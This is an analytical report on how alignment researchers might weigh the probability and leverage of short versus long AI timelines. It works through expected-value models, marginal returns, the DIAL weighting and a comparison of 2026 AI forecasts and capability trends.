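# Leverage and Probability in Choosing Which AI Timelines Alignment Research Should Target

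## Background: what it means to aim alignment research at a timeline

AI alignment is research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Most alignment researchers want their results in place before AI starts to transform the world. Nobody knows when that will happen, and a project that makes sense if it happens in four years can be nearly useless if it happens in twenty-five, and vice versa. Anyone who picks a project is therefore betting, at least implicitly, on when the transformation will start.

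Two hypothetical researchers both give a 40% chance that AI will be able to do all of AI research without human help within five years, a 30% chance that this happens in the ten years after that, and a 30% chance that it happens later or never. One tests safety training on current models. She takes a language model trained to refuse dangerous requests, looks for situations where the training fails, and tries fixes. Each round takes months, and developers can use what she finds in their next model. The other is developing a mathematical theory of agency, which would explain what it means for a system to have goals, to hold beliefs about a world that contains the system itself, and to keep or change its goals as it learns. He expects this to take twelve years, and he doubts that the first third of the work would be of much use alone.

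If AI takes over AI research in four years, his theory will be only a third done. If that happens in twenty-five years, her findings will be about models retired long before, which may have had little in common with the ones that matter. The two share a forecast of when AI will arrive but disagree about which part of it to plan for.

### Terms

The experimenter does empirical alignment work: experiments and engineering on existing models, meant to make those models or their near successors safe. The theorist does alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual study of how agents and learning systems behave and how people could make them safe. His branch of it is called agent foundations. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, draws roughly this line. On Nesov's account, agent foundations and decision theory (the study of what it is rational to choose) have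 no hope of becoming practical for decades if only humans work on them. Interpretability (research into what a model is computing, based on its internals) and AI control (research into how to stop a possibly misaligned model from doing harm) more plausibly have uses soon. Theory is only loosely matched with slow progress, since a short proof can help next year and an experimental programme can take a decade to build.

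A timeline is the time until some stated AI milestone. Writers choose different milestones, so a date for one writer's milestone can't be used as a date for another's. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses full automation of AI research and development. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Ege Erdil asks when AI will be able to do all remote work.

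Definitions of "short" and "long" timelines also vary. In this report, short timelines are under 5 years from late 2026, medium timelines are 5 to 15 years, and long timelines are more than 15. Forethought's three scenarios, with full automation by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, fall one into each band. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, counted everything within two decades as "soon" and the five decades after that as "later", so he would have counted human-level AI in 2034 as soon, while this report counts it as medium.

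A researcher needs to know the deadline, the last moment at which research can still affect the outcome. When a reader objected that Ord's milestone was too vague to measure, Ord replied in the comments on the forum copy of *Broad Timelines* that he wanted to forecast when people need to have had their impact, for instance when they need to have solved alignment. If he used a precise milestone instead, such as "AI can replace 99% of current remote jobs", he would also have to forecast how that date relates to the deadline.

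The deadline for useful alignment research can fall before or after the AI milestone that a timeline predicts. A company has to choose a training method before it trains a system, so a better method that appears in the month of the launch comes too late for that system. But if the first AI systems able to do research stay under human control for a few years, people can keep using and extending alignment research after the milestone. Takeoff is the growth of AI from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and the faster it goes, the less time remains after the milestone.

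### The part of research that depends on the date

Much alignment research is useful on any timeline. Forethought gives the example of direct work aimed at an early arrival of AI, which also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI comes late. A project's transfer is the share of its value that remains when the timeline differs from the one it targeted. If transfer were complete for every project, it would not matter which timeline research targeted.

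The value of some work depends on when full automation arrives. Forethought judges that detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques are most valuable on short timelines, and that outreach to high-school and college students is much less valuable if full automation comes in 2027 than if it comes in 2035 or 2045. Ord lists foundational research among the activities that produce benefits only after a number of years, along with founding a field, writing a book, completing a PhD and training promising students. People can't put off all the work suited to long timelines until they know they have time, because Forethought notes that some of it loses value if nobody starts it early.

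The dispute concerns this remainder. Charbel-Raphaël, replying to Nesov, argues that if powerful AI is months or a few years away, every hour spent on deep theory with no immediate application takes time from empirical safety work on existing systems, or from governance and policy. Most of the argument about timelines and theory is about whether that trade is worth making.

### The two arguments

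The argument for targeting short timelines runs like this.

1. There is a substantial probability that timelines are short.
2. If they are short, the problem will receive little work before its deadline, and the people already in the field will do a large part of it.
3. Extra work has diminishing returns, so an added year of work does more where the total is small.
4. Researchers can see better what will help with AI that is close than with AI that is far off.
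5. So a unit of well-chosen work has more leverage (more expected impact, supposing that the given timeline is the real one) if timelines are short.
6. Theory that needs more than a decade cannot affect the outcome on a short timeline.
7. Therefore researchers should mostly aim at short timelines, and those who could do either kind of work should prefer empirical work to slow theory.

Cotton-Barratt set out the premises about small totals, diminishing returns and our clearer view of near problems. He took the last from Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, where Ord calls our poorer view of distant problems nearsightedness. Ord drew a different lesson at the time, when he thought the risk from AI was decades away. He thought specific research done early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

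The argument for targeting long timelines is as follows.

1. The techniques that researchers have now, or could have within a few years, will not make the most capable systems safe. That requires theory which does not exist yet.
2. Much of this theory has serial depth: each result builds on earlier ones, so extra people cannot squeeze the work into a few years.
3. So if timelines are short, nobody will finish the theory before the deadline, and extra effort barely changes the outcome.
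4. If timelines are long, researchers can finish it, and work that starts now may decide whether they finish in time.
5. The probability of long timelines is too large to ignore.
6. Therefore researchers who are able to do theory should do it, and should plan for long timelines.

In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen writes that if artificial general intelligence arrives in five years, everyone dies, because researchers will not solve alignment well enough by then. He takes this as a reason for people who cannot help in five years to work on things that help in twenty or fifty, alongside the work that others do for the next ten. He adds that such an outcome is no reason to think an early arrival less likely.

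The forum post *If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* reduces the argument to two assumptions: AI will probably cause a catastrophe soon, and no near-term approach can make that less likely. Long projects then win even if the researcher will probably not live to complete them. The forecast hardly matters in this version, because if near-term work is worth exactly nothing, a small chance of a long timeline is enough. (The author says in a note that they don't in fact hold this view.)

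A milder version does not claim that near-term work is useless. The introduction to a forum copy of Erdil's essay says only that serial research agendas "can work" if timelines run to several decades. Its examples are infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents that cannot represent their whole environment, and natural abstractions, the study of whether different minds arrive at the same high-level concepts. This version implies that theory becomes more valuable as timelines lengthen, but it implies nothing about the value of experiments.

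Both sides assume that theory left unfinished at the deadline contributes almost nothing. Nesov rejects that assumption, arguing that AI systems could carry unfinished research further.

### Two senses of leverage

Both sides also claim greater leverage. In a comment on Ord's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that short timelines have more leverage, partly because fewer people will have worked on the problem and partly because he thinks those futures are riskier. Defenders of theory say that their work has more leverage if timelines are long. The debate gets confused here because these claims sound contradictory, though they may answer different questions.

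Leverage can mean how much anyone could change the outcome in a given future by doing whatever works best there, or how much one particular kind of work could change it. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference. Each is the amount, in thousandths of a percentage point, by which a researcher-year spent on one kind of work reduces the risk of catastrophe if the timeline heading the column is the real one.

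| Kind of work | AI arrives in 4 years | AI arrives in 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests on current models | 6 | 1 |
| Theory of agency | 0.5 | 3 |

Greenblatt's claim and the theorist's claim are both true on these numbers. Greenblatt's compares the best entries in the two columns, 6 and 3, so the early future has twice the leverage. The theorist's compares the two entries in the bottom row, 0.5 and 3, so theory has six times as much leverage if AI comes late.

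The relevant comparison depends on who is choosing. A graduate student who could become either an experimenter or a theorist has to consider the whole table. A mathematician who would make a poor experimenter can use only the bottom row, even if somebody else could do more in the other column. Confusing the senses can lead people to infer that theory must be a poor choice because short timelines have more leverage, or that the field as a whole should plan for long timelines because theory does most good there. Either conclusion would require a comparison across kinds of work, as well as the probabilities, which the table leaves out.

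The two claims conflict if the defender of theory holds the strong form of the first premise, that nothing anyone does can avert disaster on a short timeline. Benson-Tilsen believes this about alignment research when AI is five years away. If the premise is true, every entry in the left-hand column is close to zero, so the late future has more leverage in both senses and Greenblatt must be wrong. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether near-term work can succeed at all, which a person can answer without any view on when AI will arrive.

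Leverage also varies with the resource being used. For reducing the risk that AI systems seize control, Forethought finds the highest leverage on timelines of roughly two to ten years. Direct work has the most leverage towards the early end of that range and money towards the late end, because large sums take time to spend well. For improving the world that follows if AI does not take over, Forethought tentatively favours timelines of ten years or more. Forethought presents these as rough judgements, but they suggest that the leverage of short timelines depends on who is acting and for what purpose.

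### How the premises changed between 2015 and 2026

Early arguments for targeting short timelines treated them as unlikely. Ord's 2014 essay cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. A year later Cotton-Barratt wrote that "almost everyone agrees" AI was much more likely to come later than soon. The Future of Life Institute's *Decision-relevant uncertainty in AI safety*, the summary of a grant for his work on the question, likewise assumes that superintelligent systems were probably many years away. But Cotton-Barratt argued that researchers might be neglecting early scenarios more than their low probability justified. By 2023 Benson-Tilsen was complaining of the opposite, that everyone shared the view that AI was coming soon and that projects which would help in thirty years but not in ten got no money. In 2026 Greenblatt puts the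 chance of full automation of AI research within five years at about one half. Ord, who thinks an arrival that early much less likely, believes that the people already working on AI risk hedge strongly towards it and may have gone past hedging into betting on it. Cotton-Barratt and Greenblatt both recommend more work aimed at an early arrival, but Cotton-Barratt needed a high degree of neglect to offset a low probability, while Greenblatt starts from a high probability and needs much less neglect. Someone who accepted the conclusion in 2015 because hardly anyone was working on early scenarios cannot simply rely on the same reason now that a large share of researchers work on them.

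## Expected value: how probability and leverage combine

A project's expected value is a sum over timelines. For each timeline, multiply its probability by the project's leverage on that timeline, then add up the products:

value of a project = Σ p(t) × leverage(t)

The experimenter and the theorist from the earlier example can apply this to themselves, using their shared forecast (40% short, 30% medium, 30% later or never) and the invented leverages from the table. We also assume that an arrival in ten years makes tests worth 3 and theory worth 1, and we count "later or never" as an arrival in 25 years.

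- Safety tests: 0.4 × 6 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.6
- Theory: 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4

Somebody equally good at theory and safety tests should run the tests, even though theory has three times the leverage if AI comes late. If probability moves from the short band to the long one, theory becomes the better choice once the chance of a short timeline drops below about 11%. But a theorist who will do theory anyway is right to plan for AI coming late, because nearly two thirds of the expected value of his work comes from that case.

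In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney notes that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can have more impact in. Delaney suggests focusing on roughly the 30th-percentile timeline, while granting that in theory one should weigh impact across all of them. This shortcut can distort a comparison. In the example, the 30th percentile falls within five years, and a researcher who planned only for that date would value tests twelve times as highly as theory (6 against 0.5). Summing over all timelines gives a ratio of about 2.6.

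### The value of one more unit

The leverage in the formula has to be marginal, meaning the difference that one more unit of work makes given what other people will do anyway. Average leverage is the total effect of a field's work divided by the amount of work, and it can be much higher. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Thinking at the margin* points out that the area that deserves the most resources overall can be a poor place for the next unit if it already has plenty. So someone can consistently believe both that near-term safety work is the most important work in the field and that the next recruit should do theory.

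How fast marginal value falls depends on how the chance of success rises with effort. Cotton-Barratt's models assume that it rises with the logarithm of total effort. He had argued for this in an earlier post, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Suppose a problem has some difficulty D, so that people solve it completely once they have spent D units of work on it and get nothing before that. Nobody knows D, even to an order of magnitude. (As a rough test of that degree of ignorance, he suggests that no tenfold range of difficulty should get more than about 30% of the probability.) A simple way to represent this is to spread the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, from the smallest plausible difficulty x to the largest plausible difficulty y. The chance of success by the time people have done z units of work is then

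ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

and every doubling of effort adds the same amount to it. The derivative gives the chance that one further unit solves the problem:

1 / (z × ln(y/x))

Suppose a problem could need anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years. A field that puts in 100 researcher-years has a 25% chance of solving it, and one more researcher-year adds about 0.11 percentage points. With 1,000 researcher-years, the chance is 50%, and one more adds only 0.011 points. The average researcher-year in the larger field has contributed 0.05 points, almost five times as much as the next one will.

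Some problems may have no solution, so Cotton-Barratt, in a reply to a reader, says to multiply the estimate by the probability that the problem is solvable. A theorist who thinks there is a 50% chance that no usable theory of agency exists should therefore halve the estimate. The logarithmic rule also applies only when researchers know very little about the problem. If they know, for example, that it requires a long stretch of routine work, the curve will look different.

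### The direct-value model

Cotton-Barratt used this rule in 2015 to compare two problems. S is the safety problem that people face if roughly human-level AI arrives in his "soon" period, which runs to 2035, and L is the one they face if it arrives in his "later" period. For either problem X, he defines:

- p(X), the probability that X is the problem people actually face;
- m(X), the probability that one more unit of work on X solves it;
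- v(X), the expected value of that unit;
- r(X), the total work that X will receive before its deadline if it is the real problem, with each piece weighted by its relevance;
- n(X), the relevance of a unit of work done now, which allows for nearsightedness.

The value of a unit is the chance that the problem is real times the chance that the unit solves it, so v(X) = p(X) × m(X). He leaves out how much a solution is worth, in effect treating success as equally valuable in both cases. Under logarithmic returns the marginal chance of success is proportional to 1/r(X). A unit of work done today counts as only n(X) relevant units, so m(X) is proportional to n(X)/r(X). Dividing one problem by the other gives

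v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

The fuller version in his appendix has a fourth ratio, which compares how widely the possible difficulties of each problem are spread. He drops it because it can't matter much. If one problem's difficulty spans six orders of magnitude and the other's spans three, the ratio is only 2.

He asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, to guess the values in the formula. Eight people estimated the ratio of probabilities after a discussion. Each of the other ratios has five estimates, made without discussion. The last row belongs to his other model, described below.

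| Ratio | Estimates | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 8 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 |
| Relevance of work done now, n(S)/n(L) | 5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Total work before the deadline, r(L)/r(S) | 5 | 1.4 | 10 | 30 |
| Work done so far, h(L)/h(S) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem is worth about three times as much as one on the later problem, even though the median respondent thought the early problem less than a quarter as likely. Almost all of this advantage comes from the factor of 10, because the later problem would get ten times as much work, making an extra unit there a tenth as useful.

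The 3.3 is unreliable because the estimates behind it vary widely. Multiplying the three lowest estimates gives about 0.12, and multiplying the three highest gives 153. Neither combination is necessarily one person's view, but the range shows how uncertain the result is. Varying one ratio at a time and holding the others at their medians is more informative. The probability estimates move the result between about 2.6 and 26, and the relevance estimates move it between 1.1 and 6.6, so both ranges favor the early problem throughout. The estimates of total work move it between 0.46 and 9.9, so on these figures only the forecast of how much work the later problem will attract can reverse the conclusion by itself.

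That forecast also needs careful averaging. Cotton-Barratt remarks that the formula should use the expected value of 1/r, which differs from 1 divided by the expected total. Suppose later work has an even chance of totalling 100 researcher-years or 10,000. The average total is 5,050, but the average of 1/r is about 1/198, so one more researcher-year is worth what it would be in a field certain to total 198. People who think of a large, well-funded future field and forget that it may never appear will undervalue work on the later problem.

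A more basic difficulty is deciding which work counts towards which problem. A reader asked about this under *Report—Allocating risk mitigation across time*, the forum announcement of the paper. Cotton-Barratt offered three possible examples of work for an early arrival of AI: studying the designs most likely to produce AI, developing containment methods, and collecting good data on human values. He added that all of them could turn out to be useless. Two respondents who sorted existing research differently would report different ratios even if they agreed on the total amount.

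### When early work attracts later work

The direct-value model assumes that work done today leaves all other work unchanged. Cotton-Barratt calls this assumption particularly questionable and builds a second model on the opposite extreme. In that model, the total work done on each problem grows exponentially because existing work leads to more work. If someone raises the total on a problem by 1% today, then until the deadline it stays 1% higher than it would otherwise have been.

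Let h(X) be the work done on X so far. One more unit now raises h(X) by a fraction 1/h(X), and so raises the final total by the same fraction. Under logarithmic returns the chance of success depends on proportional changes, so a 1% increase helps equally whether the total is 300 or 30,000 units. The deadline drops out of the calculation, which leaves

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

Multiplying the medians gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem is worth about 1.5 times as much as work on the early one. The lowest estimates give 0.17, and the highest give 17.

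The models disagree about whether research done today adds to later work or multiplies it. Suppose a field has done 100 researcher-years of work on each of two problems, and by their deadlines the early problem will have had 300 in total and the later one 10,000. If an extra researcher-year today leaves later work unchanged, it raises the early total by 0.33% and the later total by 0.01%, so the proportional gain is about 33 times as large for the early problem. If later work grows in proportion to the work already done, the extra year raises both totals by 1%, and the choice between the problems depends only on their probabilities.

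Cotton-Barratt meant the two models to err in opposite directions and expects the truth to lie between them. He doubts the assumptions that growth is so self-driven and that it would continue without levelling off, both of which favour the later problem. He concludes only that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity on one problem often beats a typical one on the other. He also thinks that work on the later problem is useful mainly for the attention and further work it attracts, and that people doing it should try to attract more.

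Using the medians, and assuming that work on the early problem attracts no further work, each unit of work on the later problem must attract 2.3 further units of equal relevance before the direct-value result flips. Someone who spends ten years on long-timeline theory would have to bring about 23 researcher-years into the field, or roughly two students who each stay for twelve years and would otherwise have done something else. A successful founder of a research programme could manage that, but most researchers probably don't.

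Early work can also crowd out later work. In an essay on valuing research, Cotton-Barratt guesses that extra resources have little effect on other funders in the very short term, may attract more funders in the medium term, and may displace other funders in the long term, once the best opportunities are taken. If displacement outweighs attraction, a unit of early work is worth even less than the direct-value model implies.

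Growth in a researcher's own resources matters only relative to growth in everyone else's. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much AI safety work, has historically grown by 10 to 25% a year, and counts such compounding as a reason to expect more impact on longer timelines. But total work on the problem may also grow. If it grew by 25% a year and the community by 15%, the community's share after 18 years would be about a fifth of what it had been. Under logarithmic returns, its leverage would fall in the same proportion. In *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) built a tool for the related choice of how fast funders should spend money that they could instead invest. They tentatively conclude that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%, compared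 with an actual rate of at most 3% at the time.

The probabilities have also changed since 2015. With the other medians fixed, work on the early problem is worth more under the direct-value model whenever that problem's probability is more than a fifteenth of the later problem's, and under the growth model whenever it is more than a third. At even odds, early work is therefore worth 15 times as much under the first model and 3 times as much under the second. But the other medians have probably changed too. Cotton-Barratt's respondents thought that three times as much past work bore on the later problem as on the early one. If that ratio is now reversed, as someone who shares Ord's view of the field might say, then at even odds later work is worth three times as much under the growth model.

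### Which model suits a small theoretical field

Alignment theory seems closer to the growth model, because it is a small field in which a few people supply the problems, definitions and training that others need to start. A new formal definition gives other people theorems to prove, and a single supervisor can train a noticeable share of everyone who will ever work on a topic. Since h is small, one more year also increases it by a large proportion.

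The growth model only applies if the field grows, but a small field can also disappear. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts 620 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in 2025, well above the 484 that an earlier model had predicted. The same data list the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agent foundations work, with ten full-time equivalents, as having closed in 2024. Rapid growth in technical safety as a whole doesn't guarantee that theory will grow with it. If a group dissolves and nobody takes up its problems, the work it would have attracted never happens.

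The direct-value model favours the early problem mainly because it assumes the later one will get ten times as much work whatever anyone does now. That assumption is plausible for AI safety in general, since governments and companies will have longer to take an interest, but much less plausible for agent foundations. If the coming decades bring no more theory than the next few years do, r(L)/r(S) is 1 instead of 10 and the medians give 0.33, which makes later-directed theory worth three times as much as early-directed theory. At even odds, the same calculation gives 1.5 in favour of the early problem.

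Early theoretical work probably multiplies later work, though less reliably than the growth model assumes. Today's theorists may be adding to a total that would be large anyway, if many mathematicians would take up the subject once AI became alarming enough. But if the field would lapse without them, much of the later work depends on their keeping it going. Neither of Cotton-Barratt's models includes the value of keeping a field alive, which could be greater than the value either formula gives.

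### The DIAL calculation

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post by tlevin, who works on AI at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving with a focus on US policy, argues that people planning their work should ask when the most important decisions about AI will happen, rather than when AI will reach some capability. Some of those decisions come before AI reaches that capability, and some come years after. The post proposes a distribution called DIAL, for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

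The shares of decision importance come from Ryan Greenblatt, who endorsed roughly these figures in conversation. They put more weight on later years than his AI forecast does. According to the post, he gives about a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028, but only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, and 40% falls after 2036. Compared with work on 2029–2036 timelines, the post gives work on timelines before 2029 three times the leverage and work on timelines after 2036 a third as much. Multiplying each share by its leverage and rescaling to 100% gives the last column.

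| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

The multipliers come from "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in an internal Coefficient Giving survey from 2024. The author says they are quite possibly totally wrong, but thinks the arguments for higher ratios are about as good as the arguments for lower ones.

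The multipliers also determine the result. If they are all equal, the last column matches the first set of shares, 15, 25, 20 and 40%, and the period after 2036 changes from least to most important. With milder multipliers of 1.5 for the period before 2029 and 2/3 for the period after 2036, the shares are nearly even at 24, 27, 21 and 28%. If the early multiplier is m and the late one is 1/m, the period before 2029 outweighs the period after 2036 only when m is above about 1.6.

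In the post's example, a master's degree in public policy takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes its holder 40% more effective each year until 2036. On decision importance alone, the degree is worthwhile, because it adds 18 points (40% of the 45 that fall in 2029–2036) and loses the 15 that fall before 2029. After the leverage adjustment, it still adds about 17 points but loses 44, and the author concludes that it is no longer worthwhile. Any early multiplier above 1.2 makes the degree a net loss. The author's conclusion in this case therefore requires much less than a threefold advantage for early work, and it would hold despite a large error in the survey figure.

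Another weakness in the calculation is that the multipliers describe timelines ("pre-2029 worlds"), while the shares describe the dates of decisions. If full automation arrives in 2028, many important decisions may still follow in 2030 or 2034. The calculation gives those decisions the multiplier for 2029–2036, even though they belong to a short timeline, where the reasons for extra leverage, such as few people having worked on the problem, may still apply. A more exact version would estimate leverage separately for each combination of arrival date and decision date, but nobody has good numbers for that.

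For theorists, the more serious limit is that a multiplier depends on the kind of work as well as the date. According to a note in the post, research aimed at longer timelines has less leverage because more people will eventually work on the problem and because researchers now have to guess at a distant situation. A degree, by contrast, remains useful in many different futures. A theorist who needs twelve years might accept both discounts and still have almost no leverage before 2029, because the work won't be finished. Reversing the multipliers to 1/3, 1, 1 and 3 to represent such a person puts about 71% of the DIAL share after 2036 and 3% before 2029.

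A theorist could use those shares to decide which period to plan for, but not whether to do theory. Choosing between kinds of work requires the totals before rescaling, because rescaling each kind to 100% removes the difference in how much good each does overall. In the example at the start of this section, theory gets 64% of its expected value from a late arrival and safety tests get only 8% of theirs, yet a year of tests is worth 3.6 and a year of theory 1.4.

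## Probability: how likely short and long timelines are

The experimenter and the theorist share the same forecast, but real forecasters disagree widely. In November 2026, one group said AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers during 2027. Six months earlier, a panel of experts had predicted general AI around 2050, if it arrives this century at all.

### The newest forecasts

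The earliest date comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of a very fast takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather do research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timelines among them, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

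The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. In April and May 2026 it asked them about AI that beats top professionals across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, gives the experts' median as 2050. According to the institute's own summary, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), that median is conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, to which the panel gives a median probability of 80%.

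In late July, the central estimate of about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was that the "first general AI system" would arrive in October 2032. Greenblatt and Ord stated their forecasts in the spring, and Ord repeated his median in July.

| Forecaster | Stated | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
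| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Greenblatt | March 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | None stated |
| Ord | Spring 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific progress | About 20% within 5 years; median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None stated |
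| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI that beats top professionals across non-physical work at limited cost | Median 2050 | Arrival before 2100 |

These forecasters predicted dates for different events. A company could prefer an all-AI research staff to an all-human one while still getting its best results from a mixture of the two. It would then have a superhuman AI researcher but not full automation, so Lifland and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if Greenblatt is right that full automation takes until 2031. Ord's milestone may come later still, because it requires AI to be changing the world already. A system that could double the rate of scientific progress doesn't meet his definition if there are too few chips to run it widely.

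The conditions matter as much as the definitions. Lifland and colleagues set aside futures in which governments or companies slow AI down, while Ord's distribution has to cover them. The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that general AI arrives this century, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. Without that assumption, the chance of arrival by 2050 is about 40% (half of 80%), and the date by which arrival has an even chance is later than 2050. This calculation is approximate because the two medians may come from different panelists.

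Some forecasts don't specify a clear milestone. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI (artificial general intelligence), so it's unclear how anyone could judge a year later whether the prediction was right.

The closest to a fair comparison over time is between an earlier forecast by Kokotajlo and his group's 35–65% chance before 2028, which are for almost the same milestone. The earlier forecast, which Ord reproduces, was made before the November update and is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gave such AI a 27% chance of arriving by 2028, with a median of 2030 and a 10% chance of taking more than 25 years. So the people who follow the question most closely have changed their minds a lot within a single year.

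### Trends that point to an early arrival

The evidence that moved Lifland and colleagues most is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

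Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is now making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would historically have been. Their own model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even on Kokotajlo's settings. They then projected forward in several ways:

- Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its judgement about which experiments are worth running) in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027.
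- Extending the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027.
- Extending what staff say about their own productivity gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure gives February 2027.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they draw heavily on METR's estimate and on data from one company, Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress is unusual, the methods will all be wrong in the same direction.

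A longer-running measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. At an 80% success rate, it rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. METR now has trouble measuring this growth, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

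Recent forecasting errors also suggest earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94% by September. These errors are a good reason to move the panel's 2050 estimate earlier, but they support a bigger correction for some milestones than for others. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic output and employment by now. They have underestimated AI's performance in tests more clearly than how fast it changes the world, and changing the world is part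 of what Ord's milestone requires.

Company leaders' predicted dates for AGI have also moved closer. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said two to three, according to *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* in Tom's Guide. He has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention, so his dates deserve less weight than a forecast made only for accuracy.

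### Reasons to expect a later one

METR's headline figure depends on how one analyses the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times and that including other companies' models brings the figure down to 1.4. Some of Anthropic's gain may therefore be catching up with competitors. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. METR also warned that its index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up since.

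The strongest evidence against very short timelines comes from how AI performs inside the companies that build it. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how often their models succeed at real internal tasks. At an 80% success rate, the models can do tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

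A gap of that size, a factor of 33, is about five doublings. It would close in about 20 months if performance on real work doubled at the benchmark rate of once every four months. The essay's more damaging claim is that real-world performance doubles more slowly. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either the METR trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Five months at one company isn't much data, but if the slower growth continues, the gap could delay automation by many years.

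METR's finding and the OpenAI figures can both be right. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, and an assistant that often fails without help can still save a researcher a lot of time. The doubled pace is evidence of how much AI helps researchers, but full automation requires AI that works alone. The forecasts for 2027 assume that AI will soon progress from helping researchers to working without them.

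Ord doubts it will be so quick. He thinks the biggest recent gains are in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each attempt and train the model on its successes. A computer can't check the choice of which questions to study in the same way. He also expects growth in computing power to slow down, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending.

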